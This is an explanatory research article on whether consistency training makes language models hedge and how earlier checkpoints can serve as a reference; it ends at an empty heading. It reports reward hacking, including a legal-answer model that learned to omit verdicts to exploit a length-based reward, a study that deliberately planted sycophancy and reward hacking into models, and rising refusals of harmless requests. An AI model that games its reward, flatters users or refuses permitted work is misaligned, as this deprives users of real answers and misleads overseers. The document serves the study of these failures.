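# Comparing hedging before and after consistency training with base-model checkpoints

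## Consistency training, hedging and the idea of an earlier model as a reference

Consistency training methods reward a language model when its outputs agree with each other, on related inputs or over repeated samples, without using correct answers as labels. Developers use them to remove contradictions, but they can also make a model noncommittal on questions it used to answer firmly. The new answers alone are not enough to tell whether that change is a gain or a loss. A record of what the model knew before the training would help, and one often exists because developers save copies of a model as they train it.

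In a hypothetical case, a model is asked before consistency training whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and it answers "yes". In a separate conversation, it is asked whether it is false that the Danube is longer, and it again answers "yes", contradicting its first answer. Consistency training penalizes this pair of answers, and afterwards the model answers both questions with "it depends on how you measure a river". This removes the contradiction, but the model no longer answers the question, even though the Danube is more than twice as long as the Rhine and no sensible way of measuring would reverse the order.

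The same hedge could have either of two causes. The model may never have learned river lengths reliably, in which case its early "yes" was little better than a guess and the hedge is an improvement. Or it may have had the right answer stored all along, and training pushed it towards a reply that cannot contradict anything because it asserts nothing.

Real training runs have produced probabilities that are consistent but uninformative. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained a small open model four times with a penalty for incoherent probabilities alongside an ordinary loss for factual accuracy. Median incoherence on claims paired with their negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but in two of the four runs the model's probabilities stopped tracking the truth. In one form of this collapse, the model gave every claim a probability of 0.5. In another, it gave extreme probabilities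 that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts. Dragonevskiy measured these probabilities from the model's yes and no tokens, so the runs show that there is an incentive to be consistent without being accurate, but not how often it leads to hedged prose.

### Training stages and checkpoints

A modern language model is trained in several stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the resulting base model as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but adapted to no particular task. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, then continues training on a much smaller set of example requests with good responses. It shapes how the model responds more than what it can do. In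 reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and a reward scores them. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

Consistency training usually comes after some or all of these stages. A developer can use the method of either later stage, fine-tuning the model on those of its own outputs that agree with each other or rewarding agreement in reinforcement learning.

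A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one moment in training. Anyone who has it can load it and question the model as it was before later training. Few developers publish many checkpoints, but the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released 380, drawn from every stage of training, along with six open models and the report *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion more in a "mid-training" stage, which used more carefully curated data and longer documents. The team then trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, so developers don't always follow the textbook order of stages.

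One of those five specialists learned instruction following together with abstention, or when not to answer. A model can therefore pick up a habit of declining in a training stage unrelated to consistency. Anyone who compares only the finished model with the base model will find that habit and may attribute it to the wrong stage.

### Why anyone trains on agreement

Consistency between a model's answers is attractive as a signal when no one can check whether they are correct. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 50% chance of Argentina winning the 2026 football World Cup. Nobody could grade that forecast in 2023, but if the same model gives Argentina less than a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. Each consistency check relies on a rule that when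 inputs are related in a certain way, the true answers must be related in a corresponding way. A violation proves that there is an error but doesn't show which answer is wrong.

A check of this kind can also serve as a training signal. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) assumed that a pretrained model already contains concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness, so training only has to draw them out. Their algorithm searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that break no simple logical rule, such as that two different answers to one problem cannot both be right. Without such rules, the algorithm could make the labels predictable by giving every example the same one. On a test of common misconceptions and a test of grade-school mathematics, training on the labels it found matched training on the correct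 ones.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the whole family of methods as one loss, a number that training tries to make small:

L = E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here x is an input, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two views of it, such as two wordings, two answer formats or two random samples. f is whatever the method extracts from the model under each view, d is a distance between the two results, and E is the average over inputs and pairs of views. The formula does not include the correct answer.

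The Danube questions fit this form. Let p be the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a claim is true, and p′ the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the claim's negation is true. A coherent model has p + p′ = 1. Dragonevskiy measures the violation as |p + p′ − 1| / 2, which is the guaranteed profit, per unit staked, of a bettor who trades against both probabilities. This is the general loss when f is the probability of the claim (p under the plain wording and 1 − p′ under the negated one) and d is half the absolute difference between the two values.

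A model with p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.6 incurs a penalty of 0.25. Training can reduce the penalty to zero by moving the pair to 0.95 and 0.05, which is the correction the developer wanted. It can also reach zero by moving the pair to 0.05 and 0.95, which is coherent but false, or to 0.5 and 0.5, which is coherent but uninformative. More generally, every distance is zero if f returns the same output for every input and every view, as it does when a model answers "it depends" to everything.

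Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for optimizing self-consistency much more widely, also warn of "overly conservative behaviors that trivially avoid contradiction". They propose adding an objective that rewards helpfulness and specificity, or limiting how far the model may drift from its starting point. How much an objective rewards hedging depends on its details. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, can also pass for consistency. When Africa and Mani applied seven consistency methods to 108 models with deliberately planted faults, the methods generally suppressed some of the faults but amplified sycophancy.

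### Hedging and confidence

A hedge is an answer that expresses doubt or withholds commitment, from "probably" to "it depends" or "I don't know". Abstention, in which the model gives no answer, is the strongest hedge. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, give this example about Barack Obama: "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." They score its decisiveness by the probability that a reader would assign to the claim from the wording alone, so hedging in this sense is a property of the text.

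Confidence is a property of the model's distribution over answers. To measure it, researchers randomly sample many answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and count the answers in each group. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of asking for the capital of France. "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group, while answers of Rome or Berlin form others. The model's semantic confidence is the largest group's share of all the answers, so if 16 out of 20 answers mean Paris, it is 80%.

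A model's hedging may not match how consistently it answers. It might answer 1961 in all twenty samples and add "I'm not sure" each time, or give five different years and state each one flatly. Yona, Aharoni and Geva measure how well the two match with a faithfulness score, which for an answer with a single claim is 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|. The model that always answers 1961 has a confidence of 1. If its wording would leave a reader 50% confident in the answer, its decisiveness is 0.5 and so is its faithfulness. When they tested Gemini and GPT models with an ordinary prompt, the models did not hedge at all, however much their sampled answers varied. When the prompt asked for expressions of uncertainty, the models hedged some answers, but the hedges were only weakly related to confidence. These tests involved no consistency reward, so a firm answer from before consistency training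 is poor evidence that the model was confident.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it holds at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error. *Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan, 2026) traces this measure to papers by Naeini and colleagues (2015) and Guo and colleagues (2017). To calculate it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The example below uses 100 invented answers in three bins.

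| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 20 | 30% | 8 (40%) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 50% to 80% | 30 | 60% | 18 (60%) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Above 80% | 50 | 90% | 40 (80%) | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is 0.02 + 0.00 + 0.05 = 0.07. This model is slightly underconfident at the bottom of the scale and overconfident at the top.

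However, a model can have a low calibration error without showing users which answers to trust. The model in the table gets 66 answers right out of 100. If it attached a confidence of 66% to every answer, all of them would fall into one bin, with no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the error would be zero. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point about hedging in words, where a model that hedges uniformly can match its own error rate and still give no signal on any single question. Abstentions are even harder to detect from the score because, as Mohammad and Hasan note, the standard calculation covers only the questions that receive a prediction. An improved calibration score after consistency training therefore does not show whether the new hedges are in the right places.

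### Goodhart effect and learned humility

A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing a system to score well on a measure makes the measure stop tracking what it stood for. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example in which a model does best by refusing to commit to an answer. The task was to answer legal questions with a yes or a no, but the reward scored surface features of the prose, including length, and did not penalize a missing verdict. Because length was capped, the verdict line used tokens that could have earned reward as more legal prose. The paper proves that omitting the verdict is the best response to this reward, assuming the model can write equally impressive text with or without one. Optimizing for agreement can also produce a Goodhart effect, and *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) uses the word "Goodharting" for pushing coherence too far.

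Learned humility is a drop in expressed confidence that is warranted by how likely the model is to be wrong. Two of the training set-ups in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) show why the definition needs the word "warranted". Both fine-tune a model on multiple-choice medical questions, with "I don't know" replacing some of the correct answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. One uses "I don't know" for the questions the base model got wrong, and the other uses it for a random 30%. Both models learn to write the phrase, but only the first set-up's examples tie it to the model's own mistakes. Counting hedges would not distinguish the two models without also knowing which questions each model hedges on and how it answered them before training.

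### The earlier model as a reference

That design uses an earlier model as a reference, as research on abstention routinely does. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) labels test questions "known" if the initial model answers them correctly and "unknown" if it does not. The trained model should keep its accuracy on the known questions and abstain on the unknown ones. This sorting requires an answer key, which consistency training does not use. Without one, the earlier model's confidence has to substitute for its correctness, and it is a fair substitute only to the extent that the model is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models tend to be well calibrated, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that later training tends to damage calibration.

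A base model has confidence in the sense just defined, because one can sample its answers and count them, but it has no settled habit of hedging. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. It may continue the question about the Danube as an encyclopedia entry, a quiz or a forum argument, and a "probably" in the output belongs to the kind of text it is continuing. Counting the base model's hedges would therefore mostly measure the effect of the prompt. Researchers can instead compare the base model's confidence with the trained model's hedges, looking for questions on which the base model's sampled answers nearly all agreed but the trained model now declines to commit.

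The pre-consistency checkpoint is the model saved just before consistency training began. It has usually been through instruction tuning and tends to answer questions. It can receive the same question in the same format as the final model, so the hedges in their answers can be compared directly. A hedge is new if it appears after consistency training on a question that the pre-consistency checkpoint answered without hedging.

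Neither comparison is enough alone. Comparing only with the base model would wrongly blame consistency training for hedges that came from an earlier stage, such as the abstention training in *K2-Horizon*. Comparing with the pre-consistency checkpoint isolates the right stage, but some of that checkpoint's firm answers may have been guesses, and replacing a guess with a hedge is no loss. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, a point that *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* takes from earlier work by Kalai and colleagues, so training for these benchmarks favors guessing.

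The pre-consistency checkpoint shows that the "it depends" answer about the Danube is new, and the base model helps show whether the hedge reflects real uncertainty. If 19 of the base model's 20 sampled answers name the Danube as the longer river, ignorance is an unlikely reason for the hedge. If only 11 do, the model was close to guessing and the hedge is justified. The wording of the question matters because a base model's answers can fail to reflect information it stores. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on the truth of plain and negated statements. Simple classifiers could identify the truth from every model's internal states almost perfectly, yet several base models gave answers that did not use this information, a problem that later training fixed. A base model that gives inconsistent answers when asked whether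 it is false that the Danube is longer may only be mishandling the negation, so its confidence should be measured with the plain question.

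## Which consistency objectives reward hedging and which remove it

A consistency objective can increase or reduce hedging, depending on how it scores noncommittal answers and whether anything besides agreement constrains the model's answers. A model can avoid a penalty on contradictions by committing to nothing, whereas a majority-vote reward usually pushes it towards a single firm answer.

### Coherence penalties and the 0.5 solution

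Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to a claim and 0.2 to its negation, which total 1.1 instead of 1. The imaginary trader in Dragonevskiy's measure can then sell the model one ticket for 0.90 that pays 1 if the claim is true and another for 0.20 that pays 1 if it is false. The trader collects 1.10 and pays out 1 either way, for a sure profit of 0.10. That is 0.05 per ticket, which matches |0.9 + 0.2 − 1| / 2. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed profit a Dutch book.

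The trader can't profit from a model that gives 0.5 to both statements, but hedging this way can make the model less accurate. The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared gap between a probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. If the claim is true, the first model's probabilities score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, an average of 0.025. The model at 0.5 scores 0.25, ten times as high.

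| Probability of the claim | Probability of its negation | Incoherence | Average Brier score if the claim is true | Average Brier score if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.725 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

If the claim is false, the model at 0.5 scores better because confident errors are penalized heavily. Over many such claims, the two models score equally when about 68% of the claims are true. Moving to 0.5 therefore improves a model's score if it is right less often than that, and otherwise lowers it.

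If a model assigns 0.9 to a claim and 0.2 to its negation, the smallest correction that makes the pair coherent is to 0.85 and 0.15. This improves the Brier score whether the claim is true or false. Dragonevskiy proves that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones always improves the score, so coherence and accuracy are compatible. But the penalty alone does not keep the model at the nearest coherent pair, because the model can drift from there to 0.5 and 0.5 without increasing the penalty.

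The last row of the table resembles the model that answered "yes" to both Danube questions. The nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, and moving there improves the score from 0.41 to 0.25. Hedging can thus be the smallest change that removes a contradiction. The result is still poor if the model knew the river lengths and only mishandled the negation, because 0.9 and 0.1 would have scored 0.01.

A model that handles negation poorly is also likely to end up assigning probabilities of 0.5. If it does not distinguish a claim from its negation, it gives both the same probability, x, and incurs a penalty of |2x − 1| / 2, which is zero only at x = 0.5. It can therefore satisfy the objective by becoming completely uncertain about every claim, without learning what "not" does.

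### What arbitrage scores miss

The same idea extends from pairs of statements to any set of logically related claims. Dragonevskiy defines the exploitability of a set of probabilities as the largest profit per unit staked that a trader can guarantee. This equals the smallest ε for which shifting each probability by at most ε can make the set coherent. Bets on two statements can detect errors with negation and rewording, while bets on three can detect errors with conjunction ("A and B" cannot be more likely than "A" alone) and with transitive relations such as "longer than". Checking every possible bet is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for large sets, and practical audits use only bets on a few statements.

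Before training anything, Dragonevskiy measured exploitability in four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median was at most 0.024 in every model, below the 0.05 threshold Dragonevskiy had set in advance for the problem to be worth pursuing. Dragonevskiy later added a measure of informativeness, 1 − H(p)/H(0.5), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Informativeness is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.53 at 0.9 and 1 at complete certainty. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored close to 1 on almost every kind of claim, so some of its apparent coherence was overconfidence.

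A model can therefore have a low exploitability score whether it is certain of everything or of nothing. Reporting informativeness alongside the score distinguishes these cases. If exploitability and informativeness both fall towards zero during consistency training, the model is approaching the 0.5 solution.

### Training against the trader

Dragonevskiy then used the trader to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The control arm trained only on factual statements with known answers. The other arm received identical batches and the same factual loss, plus a penalty equal to the profit of the best possible trader. The trader could bet on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in two formats, a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question. The two formats mattered because the untrained models often gave conflicting answers across them, which Dragonevskiy traces to pretraining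 on authors who contradict each other. Each arm had four 1,000-step runs with different random seeds.

On average, the control arm correctly answered 86.2% of new factual questions and 95.0% of questions that required chaining comparisons. The arm with the trader averaged 78.9% and 70.4%, but its runs differed widely. One run cut the median incoherence on negations to 0.006 and still scored 85.5% and 97.5%, about as well as the control arm. The two runs that collapsed also became coherent, but their accuracy on the chained questions fell to chance.

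Only the collapse to 0.5 resembles hedging. The collapse to extreme probabilities is also a Goodhart effect, but it makes the model more confident, so someone who looks only for new hedges after consistency training would miss it. Both forms appeared in runs that included an ordinary factual loss, so some accuracy training elsewhere in the mixture is not enough to prevent collapse.

The repair added a penalty to the claims that the trader bets on. This "Brier anchor" is μ(p − t)², where t is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and the weight μ was 0.5. Dragonevskiy left claims about fictional things unanchored, because 0.5 is an honest answer to them. The main version also reduced the weight on the trader's profit from 1 to 0.3. Eight of its ten runs met the criterion for stability. Of the other two, one degraded badly and one scored 84.0% on chained questions, just below the required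 85%. Average factual accuracy was 84.8%, slightly above the control arm's 83.2%.

The anchor may not be the only reason the repaired version avoided the collapse. Dragonevskiy also scored a checkpoint every 200 steps on separate validation questions and kept the best one, which can discard a model that collapses late in training. Four runs with the trader's weight back at 1 also avoided the earlier collapse, but they used both the anchor and checkpoint selection. No run used the trader with checkpoint selection but without the anchor. The repair also did not fully carry over to a 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs fell to 51.3% on factual questions. In four small follow-up runs, either a weaker trader or a stronger anchor prevented the collapse.

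The more serious limitation for label-free training is that the anchor needs correct answers, and a developer who has them for every claim has little need for a consistency reward. Anchoring only the claims with known answers is a possible compromise, but the result then depends on how well the model generalizes from those claims to the rest.

Dragonevskiy's "base" column refers to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before consistency training, not to a pretrained base model. The probabilities in these experiments come from answer tokens, so a model stuck at 0.5 may write a flat "yes" in half its samples and a flat "no" in the other half, without ever writing "it depends". Semantic confidence would then fall to about 50%, but a count of hedges in the text would miss the collapse.

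### Hedging in words

Answering "it depends" to every rephrasing of a question is the verbal counterpart of the 0.5 solution. How well this strategy is rewarded depends on the rule for comparing answers. A rule that penalizes only contradictions fails a firm "yes" paired with a firm "no" and passes every other pair. A stricter rule rewards two answers only when they mean the same thing, so it also fails a hedge paired with a firm answer.

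A small calculation shows how differently these rules treat the first few hedges. Suppose a model hedges at some rate and, when it doesn't hedge, answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. Its response to each wording is independent of the others, and two hedges count as agreeing.

| Share of answers that are hedges | Pairs that pass when only contradictions fail | Pairs that pass when meanings must match |
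|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 10% | 74% | 56% |
| 50% | 92% | 42% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the contradiction rule, every added hedge raises the pass rate. Under the matching rule, occasional hedges lower it because they are usually compared with a firm answer. If h is the share of answers that are hedges, a new hedge matches with probability h, and a new firm answer matches with average probability 0.68 × (1 − h). The two probabilities are equal when h is about 40%. Below that share, training should remove hedges, and above it, training should add them until the model hedges almost every time.

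The matching rule therefore tends to amplify the habit a model starts with. Instruction tuning matters because a tuned model may already hedge often enough on some kinds of question for the rule to reinforce hedging there, but remain well below that threshold on others. A judge that doesn't count two vague answers as agreement removes the incentive to hedge, but it has to tell an empty "it depends" from an accurate one.

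### Choosing the highest-scoring sample

Many label-free methods sample several answers, keep the one with the highest score and fine-tune the model on it. Africa and Mani analyzed when this makes a fault more common. Let η(s) be the share of answers with score s that show the fault. If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer shows the fault at least as often as a randomly sampled one, and taking more samples never weakens the effect. If η never rises, selection makes the fault rarer or leaves it unchanged, and if η is constant, selection doesn't change how often the fault appears.

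The proof works for any property that an answer either has or lacks, so it applies to hedging as well as to the fault. This is an inference, since Africa and Mani did not study hedging. Suppose a model hedges in 20% of its samples. If hedged answers always outscored firm ones, the best of three samples would be a hedge 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time, and the best of eight would be a hedge 83% of the time. If hedged answers always scored lowest, the best of three would be a hedge less than 1% of the time.

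Whether consistency training rewards or removes hedging depends on the scorer. One of the methods that Africa and Mani tested picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, which could favor hedges because they often use stock phrases. A scorer trained to value specific, helpful replies could favor answers without hedges. A developer can check this before training by sorting sampled answers by score and counting the hedges at each level.

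Africa and Mani's experiments suggest some caution about blaming selection for whatever happens next. They fine-tuned seven open models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, to show one of four faults. They then had each consistency method produce training examples or a training loss, trained the model again and compared the fault rate before and after. The results differed sharply by fault:

| Planted fault | Share of runs in which the fault became less common |
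|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after training on narrow harmful advice) | 72% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% |
| Reliance on spurious correlations | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

In most cases the fault rate differed by less than ten percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers, too little for selection to explain the changes. In a reward hacking test, training on a single unselected sample worked as well, or nearly as well, as choosing among many. Africa and Mani concluded that the main cause was probably the difference in style and content between the training text and the model's usual output.

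Africa and Mani tested this with a simpler procedure, in which the model generated its single most likely answer to each prompt and then trained on it, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, but sycophancy fell by only 0.7. Under two of the consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 4.2 and 7.8 points. They attribute this difference to selection and scoring. However, the larger rise came from a method in which the model revises its own draft. That method never picks the best of several samples, so the theorem about selection does not explain the rise.

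Hedging could rise after consistency training because the model trained on its own text, rather than because the training selected for agreement. A control model trained on its own unselected outputs would help separate these two causes.

Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many different forms. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training preserves behavior that stays the same under rewording and suppresses behavior that changes. Hedging looks more like sycophancy in this respect, because "It depends on several factors" fits almost any wording of almost any question. This similarity is a reason to measure hedging, but it doesn't establish that hedging would rise.

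The study also included two methods that train the model to respond to a leading prompt as it would to a neutral one. The target is the model's answer to the neutral prompt in one method and its internal activations on that prompt in the other. Both targets are fixed, so the model cannot reduce its loss by making its responses to both prompts vague. Training should make answers to leading prompts hedge where the neutral answers hedge and lose their hedges where the neutral answers are firm. Hedging would then depend on where the targets came from, though this is again an inference from the design.

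### Self-descriptions that say too little

Consistency objectives can also compare what a model says about itself with what it does. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe how it handles certain requests and rewarded descriptions that matched its responses. Without safeguards, the model often ended up saying that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. Such a rule is hard to contradict, but it doesn't let a reader predict which requests the model will refuse.

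The researchers countered this in several ways. Their prompt required the model to state what it would not generate, what it would generate and under which conditions. A panel of AI judges, each following a different ethical framework, then scored whether a response complied with the rule. Such judges tend to disagree more about a vague rule than a precise one, so vagueness lowers the reward. A model that says it refuses everything and does so is perfectly consistent, so when they trained the responses as well as the descriptions, they added a penalty for generic refusals and continued ordinary instruction tuning.

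Another AI model used the descriptions to write requests that the trained model should refuse. After training on the descriptions, the model refused 92% of these, up from 36%. Some of the new rules were specific but irrelevant to the request. One request asked for help in finding university applicants from minority backgrounds who might not fit in. The original model stated a rule against discrimination, then broke it by offering to help. The retrained model also offered to help, but under a rule that listed suicide instructions, explosives recipes and the home addresses of public figures. Its answer was consistent with this rule only because the rule didn't cover the request. Checking only for vague wording would miss this way of avoiding a contradiction.

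The safeguards did not eliminate overcaution either. When Pres and colleagues trained only the responses, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. They also found that the choice of training questions mattered. If a model complies with every request in the data, a vague rule fits its behavior as well as a precise one, so precision earns no extra reward.

A second experiment in the same paper used a reward that penalizes vagueness directly. The model learned to simulate flips of 100 named coins with different biases, then had to state each coin's probability of heads. The reward was the average log-likelihood of the model's own flips under the probability it stated. If 90 of the model's 100 flips of a coin land heads, stating 0.9 scores about −0.33 per flip, while stating 0.5 scores −0.69. For a balanced coin, 0.5 is the best answer. The reward therefore favors expressing uncertainty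 only where the model's behavior varies, and computing it doesn't require the coin's true bias.

On coins held out of the consistency training, the R² between stated and simulated biases rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. This depended on keeping the flips roughly as they were, which Pres and colleagues did by adding a loss that tied the model to flips it had generated before this stage. Without that loss, the same reward would favor certainty over honest description, because the model could produce heads every time, state a probability of 1 and earn a perfect score of zero.

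### Majority votes and the loss of uncertainty

Majority-vote training is designed to push a model toward a single answer. The model answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) proved that if the most common answer stays the same throughout training and each update makes it more likely, the model's probability of giving that answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct.

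The proof concerns reinforcement learning with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimized this objective, each round would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% would rise to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Actual training takes smaller steps in the same direction. "I don't know" behaves like any other answer here, so it disappears if it starts in the minority and takes over if it starts as the most common answer and the procedure counts it as one.

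Majority-vote rewards usually compare only the final answer, not how it is worded, so "42" and "probably 42, but I'm not sure" get the same reward. In the limit that He and colleagues derive, replies that reach the majority answer keep their original proportions. The model could therefore end up answering 42 every time while hedging the same share of those answers as before. Majority voting should remove minority abstentions and raise semantic confidence, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to remove hedging words such as "probably".

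In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer at first worked as well as rewarding correct answers, but later the agreement reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps. In a smaller test, they trained on 25 problems one at a time with a related reward for confident outputs. Only three answers switched between right and wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model became surer of its initial answer.

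One variant of the confidence reward multiplies together the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, which favors short replies. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.005 for fifty. He et al. observed overly brief answers under this reward. The same bias could favor a short stock abstention if the model already produces one, although they did not report that outcome.

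Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that majority voting improved only models with specialized mathematical pretraining. When they applied it to Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, performance rose at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as the model converged towards a single output. At the extreme, a model that answered "0" to every problem would earn the full agreement reward. A search for new hedges would miss this answer because it is firm, even though it is as uninformative as "it depends".

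Developers can add a term that keeps answers diverse, but it can be too weak or too strong. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) analyzed a simplified model of training on one question, with agreement as the reward and a diversity term that pulls the answer probabilities towards equality. With ten possible answers, the only stable outcome is collapse onto a single answer if the pull is weaker than 0.1, and an even spread over all ten if it is stronger than about 0.28. Between those values, the starting probabilities determine which of the two outcomes training reaches. The even spread is the many-answer version of the 0.5 solution, so too strong a pull replaces collapse with hedging.

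In the same analysis, any diversity term that treats all answers alike preserves their ranking, so it cannot replace a wrong majority answer with a correct one. Hwang and Hwang also trained a language model on mathematics problems with a bonus for rare answers. The bonus prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 samples was correct, but it lowered the accuracy of a single sample. Lower semantic confidence after such training may therefore come from the bonus, not from the model learning about its own errors.

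### Evidence from other kinds of reward

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows that consistency can improve while a model becomes more direct. In training, a Gemma model read moral dilemmas drawn from classic novels and wrote eight arguments about each. It then compared the arguments in pairs and earned reward for those it judged best. It received no reward for reaching the same verdict twice.

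| Measure on separate tests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options swapped places, on ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Replies to personal advice questions that were indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct choice of the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The fall in indirect advice is probably smaller than the measured 19.3 percentage points, because each version of the model graded its own replies. When a larger model that took no part in the training graded them, the drop was 10.6 points. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also trained each configuration only once. Still, accuracy, which was measured without an AI judge, fell as the verdicts became more consistent, so neither greater consistency nor fewer hedges can be taken as proof of better judgment.

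The study also shows why counting words is a weak test of hedging. Words of obligation such as "must" and "should" became much more common, but so did "can", "may" and "might". A count of tentative words would therefore have recorded more hedging, even though the model's advice had become more direct. When the researchers put four worked examples in the original model's prompt instead of training it, indirect advice almost vanished. But the prompted model also declared 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5, so a model can be more direct in one setting and abstain more often in another.

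The legal model that did best by omitting its verdict offers a useful analogy for the opposite outcome, although it was not trained for consistency. *Better Call Reward* reports that, on 320 test questions, the share of replies with a verdict fell from 90.0% to 10.9% and overall accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Among replies with a verdict, 65.7% were correct after training, compared with 55.6% before, but the later figure is based on only about 35 replies, too few to establish that the model kept its ability.

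It is also unclear how far the model learned to avoid commitment. The prompt asked for the verdict at the end, so the 256-token limit may have cut off many verdicts. The experiment used a single seed, and repeating it with a higher limit would help settle the question. Studies that measure abstention after consistency training need to check that replies are complete before counting a missing answer as a hedge.

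### Predicted direction of change

The table below gives the expected effect of each kind of objective on hedging. Entries marked "inference" are based on the scoring rules and designs discussed above, not on direct measurements of hedging.

| Objective | Predicted change in hedging | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on incoherent probabilities alone | Up, towards 0.5, though false certainty is also possible | Dragonevskiy saw both in token probabilities |
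| The same penalty with an anchor to correct answers | Little unwarranted change in most runs | Dragonevskiy; requires labels |
| Penalty on contradictions between written answers | Up, from the first hedge onwards | Inference |
| Reward for written answers with the same meaning | Down if hedges are rare, up if they are already common | Inference |
| Selection of the highest-scoring sample | Up if hedges score higher, down if they score lower | Inference from the theorem of Africa and Mani |
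| Match to a fixed answer from a neutral prompt | Towards the level of hedging in the fixed answers | Inference |
| Match between behavior and a self-description in words | Up, through vague rules, unless safeguards penalize them | Pres and colleagues |
| Log-likelihood of the model's own behavior under its stated probability | Towards the real variability of that behavior, if the behavior stays fixed | Pres and colleagues |
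| Majority vote | Abstentions down unless they are the most common answer; doubtful wording may remain | Inference from the theorem of He and colleagues |
| Majority vote with a strong diversity term | Semantic confidence down; wording uncertain | Hwang and Hwang for the spread of answers |
| Argument quality (not a consistency objective) | Down | De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues |
| Surface style with no penalty for a missing answer (not a consistency objective) | Up, as missing verdicts | *Better Call Reward*; some verdicts may have been cut off |

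## What a base model's confidence measures

When a model starts to hedge after consistency training, the base model's confidence can help show whether the trained model dropped an answer it knew or stopped guessing. This works only if the base model's confidence is closely related to its accuracy. It usually is for short answers to factual questions, but less so for other kinds of question, and a confident base model can still be wrong.

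### Semantic confidence step by step

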